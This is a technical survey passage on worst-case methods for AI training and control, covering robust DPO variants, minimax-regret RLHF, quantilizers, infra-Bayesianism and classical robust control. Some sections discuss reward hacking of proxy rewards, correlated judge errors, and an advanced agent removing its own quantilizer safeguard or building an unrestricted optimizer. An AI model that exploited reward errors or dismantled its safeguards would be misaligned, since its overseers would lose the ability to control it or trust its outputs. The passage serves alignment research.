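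They propose two practical approximations. Wasserstein DPO adds a penalty proportional to the root-mean-square gradient of the loss with respect to its inputs. This approximates the worst case over a small Wasserstein ball of order two. Kullback-Leibler DPO weights the comparisons exponentially by their loss, again at a fixed temperature.

In the first experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on preferences that mixed two emotion scores, for anger and fear, with most of the weight on fear. DPO did best when evaluated on nearly the same mixture, but got worse as the weight shifted towards anger. Both robust versions stayed fairly stable. In a second experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, both robust versions beat DPO on all five measures of answer quality, three of which were not used in training.

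The evidence from general benchmarks is harder to interpret. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Kullback-Leibler DPO scored 74% against DPO's 55% with a 3-billion-parameter model, and 72% or 75%, depending on the temperature, against 62% with an 8-billion-parameter model. But on MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 44% to 34% or 36%. The DPO baseline may have been weak. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO on different data and reached 75.4% on IFEval, about as high as the best robust result.

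The larger models used temperatures of 0.005 and 0.01. At 0.005, an extra 0.01 of loss multiplies a comparison's weight by $e^2\approx7.4$, and an extra 0.1 multiplies it by nearly 500 million. Training then depends almost entirely on the comparisons with the highest losses, which may include mislabelled ones.

Estimating the best robust policy can also take more data. For a simple class of policies, Xu and colleagues proved that the error in the estimated policy parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ comparisons, whereas ordinary DPO achieves $n^{-1/2}$. In *DRO-REBEL*, Sahu and Wells (2025) proved the $n^{-1/2}$ rate for both robust versions. They also proved that no choice of radius can guarantee both this rate and coverage of the true distribution.

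Neither ball directly covers errors in what people reward. If every annotator mistakenly prefers a confident answer to a correct one, reweighting the comparisons preserves the mistake. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) has the same limit. In batches of the policy's own answers, its adversary changes only the weight of each answer's training loss, not its reward. The paper reports improvements of 9.17% and 2.49% on two sets of mathematics problems.

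### Three levels of preference shift

Group robust preference optimization protects against changes in the shares of known groups. TPO, the method of Jian and Yang, also allows changes within each group. The adversary has a separate budget at each of three levels:

- **Groups:** It moves the group shares away from their training values, up to a limit on the total variation distance.
- **Prompts:** It shifts the prompts' embeddings, at a cost that grows with the squared distance.
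- **Labels:** It reverses each recorded preference with probability at most $\rho$.

The label adversary has an exact solution. Reversing a preference changes the loss from $-\log\sigma(m)$ to $-\log\sigma(-m)$, an increase of exactly $m$. The worst-case loss is therefore

$$-\log\sigma(m)+\rho\max(m,0).$$

The ordinary DPO loss always falls as the margin $m$ increases. With $\rho$ below 1/2, the robust loss is lowest at $m=\log((1-\rho)/\rho)$, which is 2.94 for $\rho=0.05$. At that margin, the policy implies a 95% preference for the recorded choice. For positive margins, the robust loss is the same as label smoothing, which trains as if a fraction $\rho$ of the labels were wrong.

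Jian and Yang tested TPO on preferences generated from emotion scores. They changed the group shares, replaced words in prompts with synonyms and altered the mixture of scores, first separately and then together. The table shows how often a small Qwen model ranked the preferred answer higher, with accuracy for the worst group in brackets.

| Training | Original distribution | All three shifts |
|---|---|---|
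| DPO | 86.9% (77.8%) | 82.6% (76.4%) |
| Wasserstein DPO | 84.9% (84.1%) | 84.2% (78.8%) |
| TPO, groups only | 84.9% (77.3%) | 82.1% (76.1%) |
| TPO, labels only | 85.6% (78.3%) | 83.2% (76.1%) |
| TPO, prompts only | 85.9% (83.8%) | 84.4% (79.7%) |
| TPO, all levels | 87.0% (85.1%) | 85.3% (79.9%) |

Most of the gain came from perturbing the prompts, even for shifts at the other levels. When only the preferences changed, average accuracy was 85.0% after training against prompt perturbations and 83.3% after training against label changes. When only the group shares changed, the worst group's accuracy was 80.4% with prompt perturbations and 76.8% with group reweighting. The prompt perturbations seem to act as a general regularizer, so the results do not show that each part of the ambiguity set protects against the shift it describes.

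The results also depend on the model and on which labels are reversed. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, TPO again had the best average accuracy, but Wasserstein DPO did worse than ordinary DPO on average in all five settings. When Jian and Yang reversed some training labels at random, a method designed for random label noise beat TPO. TPO did best when they reversed the clearest preferences and the share of reversed labels was high.

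### Worst-case regret over rewards

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, return to uncertainty about the reward, which they model with a Wasserstein ball of distributions over reward functions. A policy's expected reward depends only on each answer's average reward, so the set becomes much simpler and the analysis doesn't need Wasserstein duality. For each prompt, the adversary can change the answers' rewards by a total of at most $\delta$.

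If the aim is to maximize worst-case value, the adversary does best by lowering the reward of the most probable answer by $\delta$. With $\pi_i$ as the probability of answer $i$ and $\hat r_i$ as its proxy reward, standard DRO solves

$$\max_\pi\ \Big[\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i\Big].$$

Regret instead compares the policy with the best answer under the same altered rewards. Raising the reward of answer $i$ by $\delta$ improves that alternative by $\delta$, but also improves the policy by $\delta\pi_i$. The worst-case regret is therefore

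$$\max_i\big[\hat r_i+\delta(1-\pi_i)\big]-\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j.$$

For example, suppose three answers have proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and the total perturbation is 2.

| Probabilities | Expected proxy reward | Worst-case expected reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Worst-case value leads to an even split between the first two answers, although the proxy ranks one above the other. Minimax regret keeps three quarters of the probability on the first. Wang and colleagues find these probabilities with a "water-filling" rule. It lowers a threshold $t$ until the rewards above it exceed it by a total of $\delta$. Here, $(3-t)+(2-t)=2$ gives $t=1.5$. The second answer gets probability $(2-1.5)/2=0.25$, and the top answer gets the rest. (The threshold stops sooner if hedging would cost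 too much proxy reward.)

The two methods differ more when the second answer is worse. If its proxy reward is 1.1, DRO still splits the probability evenly, because the gap remains below the budget of 2, while minimax regret gives 97.5% of it to the first answer.

Wang and colleagues proved that if the proxy ranks all answers correctly, the regret solution has at least as high a true expected reward as the DRO solution. But with a correct ranking, always giving the top answer would do at least as well as either, so the theorem shows that hedging with regret loses no more reward than hedging with DRO when hedging is unnecessary. When the ranking is wrong, DRO can do better. For example, if the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, which the set allows, the DRO solution has an expected reward of 1.5 and the regret solution 1.25.

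### From the formula to training

A language model has far too many possible answers to list, so Wang and colleagues approximate the regret objective by adding a bonus to group relative policy optimization:

1. Sample 16 answers to a prompt and score them with the proxy.
2. Compute each answer's probability as a share of the group's total.
3. Add a bonus to every score, with larger bonuses for answers that have a high proxy reward and a low probability.
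4. Update the policy as usual, using the new scores relative to their group average.

Although the method is cautious, it adds a bonus to the reward for some answers, because regret is high when the policy rarely gives an answer that may turn out to be the best. The bonus encourages the policy to give such answers more often.

In the best version, the budget grows in proportion to the policy's divergence from the initial model. Wang and colleagues justify this with a bound on the average reward error $h(y)=|\hat r(y)-r^*(y)|$, where $r^*$ is the true reward and $\pi_0$ the initial policy. For any $\lambda>0$,

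$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h]\le\frac1\lambda\Big(D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big).$$

The last term is fixed but unknown, so the bound supports enlarging the set as the policy moves but does not determine how large the set should be.

In the experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained against a proxy that agreed with a separate gold reward model on 85.7% of comparisons. The table shows each method's highest gold reward, measured as improvement over the initial policy and averaged over five runs. None of the methods used an explicit divergence penalty.

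| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | Divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, smooth bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| Group relative policy optimization | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Proximal policy optimization (PPO) | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret, bonus for one answer only | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
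| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Standard DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

Standard DRO did worse than using the proxy with no protection, which supports the criticism that DRO is too pessimistic. The benefit of regret depends on which version is used, since the simpler one, with a bonus for one answer, did worse than both unprotected methods. DRO also used a fixed budget, so the growing budget may explain part of the difference between 0.79 and 1.43. With a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of comparisons, the methods' results were much closer because the proxy had few errors to correct.

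Wang and colleagues chose the settings for the regret method using validation data scored by the gold model. For the version that came first, they tried five rates of budget growth and four temperatures. They also needed the gold model to identify each method's peak. A developer without a gold model would have to choose the radius and the stopping point another way.

### Errors that the set misses

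A set centred on the proxy protects against errors no larger than its radius. Suppose the first answer in the worked example is a polished falsehood with a true reward of −3, while the other rewards are correct. The regret solution still gives this answer 75% of the time, so the solution's true expected reward is −1.75. Its regret is 3.75, five times the guaranteed limit. Raising the budget to 6 would include the true reward, but the solution would still give the falsehood 56% of the time. The set treats errors in any answer as equally plausible, so it gives no extra weight to an error in the answer that the model learned to exploit during training.

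An ensemble can identify suspicious answers if its members disagree, but not if they share the error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how quickly correlation limits the benefit of averaging. If $J$ judges have errors with variance $s^2$ and average correlation $c$, the variance of their mean error is

$$s^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}c\Big).$$

With $s^2=1$ and $c=0.5$, the mean error of ten judges has a variance of 0.55, about the same as with 1.8 independent judges, and no number of judges can bring it below 0.5. The remaining error does more harm when the search covers more answers. For errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Afrin and Shihab bound the expected loss of quality from choosing the best-scoring of $K$ answers by $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$, where $v$ is the variance of the mean error. For $v=0.55$, this bound is 3.5 with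 16 answers and 6.4 with 10,000.

They also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

The gold model provides such evidence only if its errors differ from the proxy's. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, both reward models belonged to the DeBERTa-v3 family, and the proxy had been fine-tuned on 20,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxy can learn the same preference, and the result will appear as an improvement in the test.

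Random noise in a gold model causes the opposite problem, because it looks like an error shared by all the judges. To correct for this, Afrin and Shihab estimate the judges' errors twice, using two quality measures with independent errors, and keep only the covariance between the two estimates. They recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact checker for mathematical answers and a separate judge.

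## Worst-case decision rules proposed for advanced AI

A powerful AI system may find strategies that nobody has tried, where a learned reward is least reliable. Two proposals from AI alignment theory address this with worst-case reasoning. A quantilizer limits how far the system departs from a trusted distribution of actions. Infra-Bayesianism replaces each hypothesis about the world with a set of distributions.

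### The quantilizer bound

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper that MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer uses a utility function $U$, which may be flawed, and a base distribution $D$ over actions, such as those a person might take. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction $q$ of $D$. No action is more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under $D$.

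Let $c(a)\ge0$ be any harm from action $a$ that $U$ leaves out. If $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_aQ(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \sum_a\frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}.$$

If the base distribution has an expected cost of 0.01, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.1. It reaches this limit only if all the harmful actions are in the top 10%. The bound holds for every non-negative cost function, so nobody has to know what the harms are.

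The $q$-quantilizer also has the highest expected utility of any policy $P$ whose expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution $D$ for every such cost function. Applying this requirement to a cost of 1 for one action $a$ and 0 for the rest shows that $P(a)\le D(a)/q$ for every action. The quantilizer maximizes expected utility by giving the best actions as much probability as this limit allows. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) puts the same limit on the adversary's reweighting.

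This leads to a robust optimization problem. If developers know only that the base's expected hidden cost is at most $k$, the adversary puts all of the cost on the action whose probability the policy has raised most. The worst-case true utility is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[U]-k\max_a\frac{P(a)}{D(a)},$$

and some quantilizer maximizes it. With a uniform base, this is the same formula as standard DRO over a total reward error. In the earlier example with proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0, the DRO solution of an even split between the first two answers is the 2/3-quantilizer.

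The table shows how the guarantee depends on $q$ when the base's utilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and $k=0.01$.

| Fraction $q$ | Expected utility $U$ | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.00 | −0.005 |

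The Kullback-Leibler penalty used in training language models gives no such guarantee. Suppose an action has a base probability of one in a billion and a cost of 10 million, for an expected cost of 0.01. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds a divergence of only about 0.013 but raises the expected cost to 10,000. The divergence is an average of log probability ratios, so it can be small even when one ratio is enormous.

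### Hidden gains and rare catastrophes

The proof requires that hidden effects are never beneficial. Carey (2019) dropped this assumption in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If an action can have a hidden benefit of up to $g$, the guarantee falls by a further $g(1-q)/q$, or $9g$ for $q=0.1$. The base may look harmless on average because its hidden benefits offset its hidden harms, but a quantilizer can keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones. If both benefits and harms are unlimited, only exact imitation of the base has any guarantee. If harms are limited and benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or ordinary maximization.

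In *When to Use Quantilization*, Carey considers it more realistic to assume that a fully general, autonomous system can have unlimited effects in both directions. Quantilization is more plausible for a limited task where doing somewhat better than a person is enough and where people's instructions and demonstrations together cover everything important.

Even when hidden effects are only harmful, the bound may be useless. If one base action in a million causes a catastrophe, a 0.1-quantilizer may cause one as often as once in 100,000 decisions. That rate may be acceptable, but a hard task may need a much smaller $q$. If only one base action in a million solves the task, $q$ has to be about one millionth for the system to find it reliably, and the bound then allows a catastrophe in every decision.

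A quantilizer's usefulness and safety depend on its base distribution. If the base is a very accurate model of human behaviour, it may predict a single action with near certainty, which leaves the quantilizer little to choose between. A broader distribution offers more options, including dangerous ones. The base's expected cost is also hard to measure when most of it comes from rare disasters, since the obvious way to estimate it is to run the base policy many times.

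### Repeated decisions

Applying the rule repeatedly weakens the bound. Suppose a system chooses two numbers between 0 and 1, its utility is their sum, and the base distribution is uniform. If it applies a 1/8-quantilizer to each choice separately, the average sum is 1.875, but some pairs become 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. If it applies the rule once to the pair, the average sum is 1.67, and no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely.

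Many small decisions can therefore combine into something that the base would almost never do. For example, a trading system might buy or sell one share every minute while another computer records each choice as a 0 or 1 and eventually runs the record as a program. A base that trades at random makes each choice half the time, so a system that doubles the probability of one choice each minute makes that choice with certainty and can write any program.

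If the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each decision, the original factor of $1/q$ still applies to the total. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* uses an assumption of this kind to extend quantilization to sequences of decisions, with a polynomial-time algorithm. The trading example violates the assumption because the harm comes from the pattern of trades.

### Tests and self-modification

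Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with misleading proxy rewards. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy rewards. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy reward was how far it leaned. An agent trained on that reward leaned forward and fell over.

The quantilizer agents beat the agents trained directly on the proxy in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, using the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations, and did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game. Only the pinball game met the theorem's condition on hidden effects, so the hopping result shows that imitating better demonstrations can help, but does not show that the theorem's guarantee was responsible. The networks also only approximated the quantilizer's distribution.

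An advanced agent might also remove its own safeguard. An ordinary utility maximizer would gain by replacing the quantilizer's random choice with the single best action. Appel's *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* addresses this by giving the agent a set of utility functions and having it maximize the worst expected utility over them. If the set contains every function that differs from $U$ by a limited amount on average under the base distribution, the result is a quantilizer. The agent then prefers to keep randomizing, because for any single action, some function in the set assigns it very low utility.

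Commenters on the post replied that this assumes a reliable limit on the errors in $U$, which is the hard part. They also noted that a broad base distribution may include many policies that build a new, unrestricted optimizer, and that these could score highly enough to make up most of the top fraction. MIRI had suggested that quantilizers would avoid such delegation, but this holds only if delegation is rare in the base distribution.

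### Hypotheses that are sets

Unlike quantilizers, which deal with errors in the utility function, infra-Bayesianism deals with errors in the agent's model of the world. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates those probabilities as it learns, but the usual guarantees assume that one hypothesis describes the true environment exactly. Appel and Vanessa Kosoy argue in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that this assumption is unrealistic for an agent in the real world. The world contains the agent itself and possibly more complex agents, so no hypothesis simple enough for the agent to compute can describe it fully.

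*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) considers a game between two learning agents, each of which assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. The strategy that does well against the whole class may itself lie outside it. If both agents use such strategies, each faces an opponent that none of its hypotheses describes.

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a closed convex set of distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "every second bit is 0" contains every distribution with that property, however complicated the other bits are. The agent values a policy by its lowest expected utility over the set. This rule is Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility, and infra-Bayesianism adds a theory of how to learn which sets are correct.

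### Updating and consistency over time

Ordinary updating can make a worst-case agent abandon its own best plan. In an example from the 2020 introduction, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments:

- **Copy:** The agent earns 1 if it names the side that came up, and 0 otherwise.
- **Reverse heads:** After tails, the agent earns 0.5 whatever it says. After heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

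After tails, the agent should say "tails", which is best in the first environment and makes no difference in the second. The table shows the expected reward, calculated before the toss, for each answer the agent might give after heads.

| Answer after heads | Copy | Reverse heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is therefore to say "tails" every time. But if the coin comes up heads and the agent considers only the rewards still possible, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers then have the same worst case, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

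The solution is for the agent to remember the reward it could have expected from the other branch. The tails branch contributes 0.5 to the expected reward in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Adding these contributions to half of each reward after heads reproduces the table, so the agent still says "tails". Each member of an infra-Bayesian set therefore consists of a measure that keeps the original probability of the observations instead of rescaling it to 1, and a constant for the utility expected in the branches that did not occur.

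The introduction covers only deterministic policies, because the environment may be able to predict or influence an agent's random number generator. A random choice that the environment could not see would raise the worst case in this example to 0.625.

### A regret bound

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove that an agent can learn in this setting. In each round, the agent chooses an action and an adversary chooses the distribution of outcomes from a set that the agent does not know at first. The adversary can change its choice over time and respond to the agent's past actions. Regret is the reward an agent could guarantee if it knew the correct set, minus the reward the learner earns.

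For tasks with $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions, and with suitably scaled rewards, the regret is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3AT},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound on total regret rises about tenfold, so the bound on average regret per episode falls to a tenth. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) had already proved a square-root bound for a simpler linear problem without states. Appel and Kosoy improved that bound too, from one that grows with the square of the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class to one that grows in proportion to it.

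Most studies of regret use a stronger benchmark, the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite a result that, in some robust problems, regret against that benchmark must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

### Pessimism and the choice of sets

Appel and Kosoy argue that a worst-case agent with low regret also does well when the environment is not hostile. Several of its hypotheses may be true at once, and its average reward eventually approaches or exceeds the highest amount that any true hypothesis guarantees. If one true hypothesis guarantees 0.5 and another guarantees 0.7, the agent's average reward is eventually at least about 0.7. But if an action would yield 0.9 and no hypothesis guarantees this, the agent may never try it.

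*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents in experiments where one option may be a trap. The infra-Bayesian agent matched or beat the Bayesian one in risky worlds, but its caution led to substantially higher regret in a relatively safe setting. When most worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent's prior was correct, the two behaved almost identically, so the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage came when that prior was wrong.

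The results also depend on how the modeler divides uncertainty between sets and probabilities. Suppose an asteroid may destroy the world whatever an agent does. Working on a long project earns 1 if the asteroid misses and 0 if it hits, while saying goodbye to friends earns 0.2 if it misses and 0.01 if it hits. If one hypothesis contains both possibilities, the worst case is a hit, so the agent says goodbye. If the two possibilities are separate hypotheses and a hit has a probability of 1%, the project has an expected utility of 0.99 and the goodbyes about 0.2, so the agent works on the project. Defenders of the theory can fairly say that an agent with suitable hypotheses would learn how likely asteroids are, but someone still has to supply those hypotheses.

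### Computation

The algorithm behind the 2025 bound is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which a polynomial-time algorithm achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$. Actions and outcomes are points in two balls, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that restricts the average outcome of each action. This algorithm tracks observed outcomes with an ellipsoid. It chooses the action with the best worst case, penalizing outcomes in proportion to how far they depart from the ellipsoid. As with robust counterparts, duality removes the inner minimization. If the observed average departs too far from the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges it, which happens only about $\log T$ times.

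Small changes make the problem NP-hard. For example, replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, makes choosing the best action NP-hard even for an agent that already knows the correct hypothesis. In another example, the agent can easily choose its best action once it knows the hypothesis, but learning the hypothesis is hard.

Restricting the adversary can make learning easier. Kosoy and Pathak describe work on smoothed adversaries, which can choose only distributions whose density is at most $1/\sigma$ times that of a fixed base distribution. This is the quantilizer's limit applied to the environment instead of the agent. The distributions that satisfy it form a convex set of the kind used in infra-Bayesianism. Under this limit, learning from a sequence of adversarial examples is as easy as learning from random ones, and it can be computationally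 efficient if the learner has a fast way to find the best hypothesis for given data. The learner in that work knows the set in advance, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent has to learn it.

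## Robust control and its worst-case guarantees

Engineers design the automatic controllers in aircraft, power stations and industrial robots using models that are never exactly right. Robust control, a field that took shape in the late 1970s, provides controllers that provably work for every system within a stated distance of the model. Some researchers now propose similar guarantees for AI.

### Feedback and gain

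A feedback controller repeatedly measures a system, which engineers call the plant, and applies a correction. Take a machine that keeps a pole upright. In a simplified model, the tilt $x_t$ changes at each step according to

$$x_{t+1}=1.25\,x_t+u_t+w_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the correction and $w_t$ is an outside push, such as a gust of wind. Without correction, any tilt grows by 25% per step, so the plant is unstable. If the controller sets $u_t=-0.5x_t$, the equation becomes $x_{t+1}=0.75x_t+w_t$. Tilts now shrink by 25% per step, and the loop is stable.

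The gain from pushes to tilt is the largest possible ratio of the tilt signal's size to the push signal's size, where size means the square root of the sum of squares over time. A steady push of 1 builds up a tilt of $1+0.75+0.75^2+\dots=4$. No other pattern of pushes produces more tilt relative to its size, so the gain is 4.

### The small-gain theorem

The growth factor of 1.25 is only an estimate, so an engineer describes the real plant as the nominal model plus an unknown error $\Delta$. This error is a stable system that turns tilts into an extra push. It might come from a wrong growth factor, a delay or a bend in the pole. The engineer knows only an upper limit on its gain, $\lVert\Delta\rVert$.

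The error turns tilt into a push, and the rest of the loop turns that push into more tilt. The sizes of the signals therefore satisfy

$$\lVert x\rVert\le4\big(\lVert w\rVert+\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert x\rVert\le\frac{4\lVert w\rVert}{1-4\lVert\Delta\rVert}\quad\text{if } \lVert\Delta\rVert<0.25.$$

The loop is stable for every stable error with a gain below 0.25. This is an instance of the small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966 for much more general systems. The limit is tight, because an extra push of $0.25x_t$ raises the factor from 0.75 to 1, so tilts no longer die away. A push of $-0.25x_t$ would speed up the recovery, but it has the same gain, so a limit on gain alone excludes it too.

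A stable loop may still perform badly. With an error of gain 0.2, the upper bound on the gain from pushes to tilt rises from 4 to 20.

### Optimal controllers without a margin

In the 1970s, many control theorists favoured the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. It minimizes the expected sum of squared deviations and squared corrections for a linear plant with normally distributed noise, so it solves a stochastic optimization problem. A Kalman filter estimates the plant's state from noisy measurements, and the controller multiplies the estimate by fixed numbers to compute the correction.

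If the controller can measure the whole state and needs no filter, the loop is guaranteed to stay stable even if the motors deliver only half the intended correction. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margin for error is guaranteed when the controller relies on a filter.

Doyle proved this with a plant that has two state variables, one measurement and one motor. Let $q$ be the weight on deviations and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise, and define $f=2+\sqrt{4+q}$ and $d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$. If the motor delivers $m$ times the intended correction, stability requires

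$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df}<m<1+\frac1{df}.$$

With $q=\sigma=1$, the upper limit is 1.056. If both are a million, it is about 1.000001, so a motor stronger than modeled by slightly more than one part in a million makes the loop unstable. Margins can also vanish for plants that are stable without control.

The conditions in the formula are necessary but not sufficient. For $q=\sigma=1$, the notes *doyle counterexample* give the stable range as 0.92 to 1.06. A simple controller of a kind common in industry keeps the same plant stable for all values from 0.33 upwards. The LQG objective averages over noise but assumes that the plant is known exactly, so optimizing it does nothing to ensure a stability margin.

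### H-infinity design and the structured singular value

H-infinity design puts a worst case into the objective. It chooses the controller $K$ that minimizes the largest gain from disturbances $w$ to the signals $z$ that the designer wants to keep small:

$$\min_K\ \max_{w\ne0}\ \frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

In the example, a correction of $-kx_t$ gives a gain from pushes to tilt of $1/(1-|1.25-k|)$, which is 4 for $k=0.5$, 1.33 for $k=1$ and 1 for $k=1.25$. By the small-gain theorem, the tolerated error rises from 0.25 to 0.75 and then to 1. No controller can reduce the gain below 1, because each push affects the tilt before the controller can respond. In practice, designers usually include the corrections and the effects of measurement noise in $z$, so the controller can't achieve robustness by using unlimited force.

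The designer picks a value $\gamma$ and checks whether some controller keeps $\lVert z\rVert^2-\gamma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$ at or below zero for every disturbance. The second term penalizes the adversary, who chooses the disturbance, by $\gamma^2$ per unit of squared disturbance, much as Wasserstein duality penalizes the adversary for distance. For linear plants, the designer can check the condition by solving matrix equations, and lowers $\gamma$ until no controller meets it.

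A limit on total gain can include errors that are physically impossible. Suppose a sensor and a motor each have an error. Signals from the motor's error reach the sensor's error 10 times larger, and signals from the sensor's error reach the motor's error at a tenth of their size:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&10\\0.1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A full trip around the loop multiplies a signal by $10\times0.1=1$ and by the gains of both errors, so the loop is stable if both gains are below 1. But the largest gain of $M$ is 10, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for errors with gains below 0.1. The theorem's limit is stricter because it also allows for an error that carries a signal from the sensor directly to the motor, which can't happen if the two parts are separate.

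The structured singular value $\mu$ removes this excess caution. It is 1 divided by the size of the smallest error with the permitted structure that makes the loop unstable, so here $\mu=1$. Computing $\mu$ exactly is NP-hard in general, but engineers can often find a good upper bound by changing units. If the motor's signals are measured in units a tenth as large, both entries of $M$ become 1, and the ordinary small-gain theorem gives the right answer.

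### Bode's integral and unstable aircraft

Some limits apply to every controller. Sensitivity, $|S(i\omega)|$, is the effect of a disturbance of frequency $\omega$ with feedback, divided by its effect without feedback. Values below 1 mean that feedback helps. If a linear plant has unstable modes that grow at rates $p_k$, and its response fades fast enough at high frequencies, then every stable controller that stabilizes it satisfies Bode's integral:

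$$\int_0^\infty\ln|S(i\omega)|\,d\omega=\pi\sum_kp_k.$$

For a stable plant, the right side is zero, so lowering the sensitivity at some frequencies must raise it at others. For an unstable plant, the right side is positive, so the increases in log sensitivity must outweigh the reductions. Stein (1989), in *Respect the Unstable*, compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not eliminate it.

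Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. In some conditions, its nose would swing away at a rate of 6 per second, doubling any deviation in about 0.12 seconds. The aircraft's frame began to bend unpredictably at about 40 radians per second, so the controller had to do all its work below that frequency. It also had to keep sensitivity low up to about 3 radians per second. If sensitivity rises steadily to a peak $s$ at 3 and stays there until 40, Bode's integral gives

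$$\ln s=\frac{6\pi+3}{40}\approx0.55,\qquad s\approx1.7.$$

The usual military safety margin corresponds to a peak of about 1.3, which would have required a growth rate of at most about 2.4 per second. Several teams using modern design software failed to find an acceptable controller before they realized that none existed. The aircraft flew under a special exemption and, according to Stein (2003), completed 374 test flights without incident.

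The Saab Gripen, a fighter aircraft that was about half as unstable, crashed while landing on one of its first test flights in February 1989. Its control surfaces reached the limit of how fast they could move, and the aircraft began to oscillate out of control. A redesigned Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons before another redesign succeeded. In the pole example, if the correction can't exceed 1, a tilt of 4 grows by exactly as much as the controller can remove, and no controller can recover from a larger tilt. The linear theory guarantees recovery from any tilt because it assumes unlimited corrections.

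Stein also discusses the Chernobyl reactor, which was unstable at low power. Written rules forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat, but on the night of the accident the operators ran it at 200 and switched off several automatic shutdown circuits. He blames the designers for relying on written rules instead of hardware that enforced them.

### Risk-sensitive control and economics

Risk-sensitive control links these methods to DRO. It replaces the expected cost with an exponential average that gives more weight to high costs. For a total cost $C$ under a nominal distribution $P$,

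$$\frac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\theta C}\big]=\max_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[C]-\frac1\theta D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}.$$

This is the penalty form of a Kullback-Leibler ball, in which the adversary chooses $Q$ and incurs a fixed penalty of $\lambda=1/\theta$ per unit of divergence.

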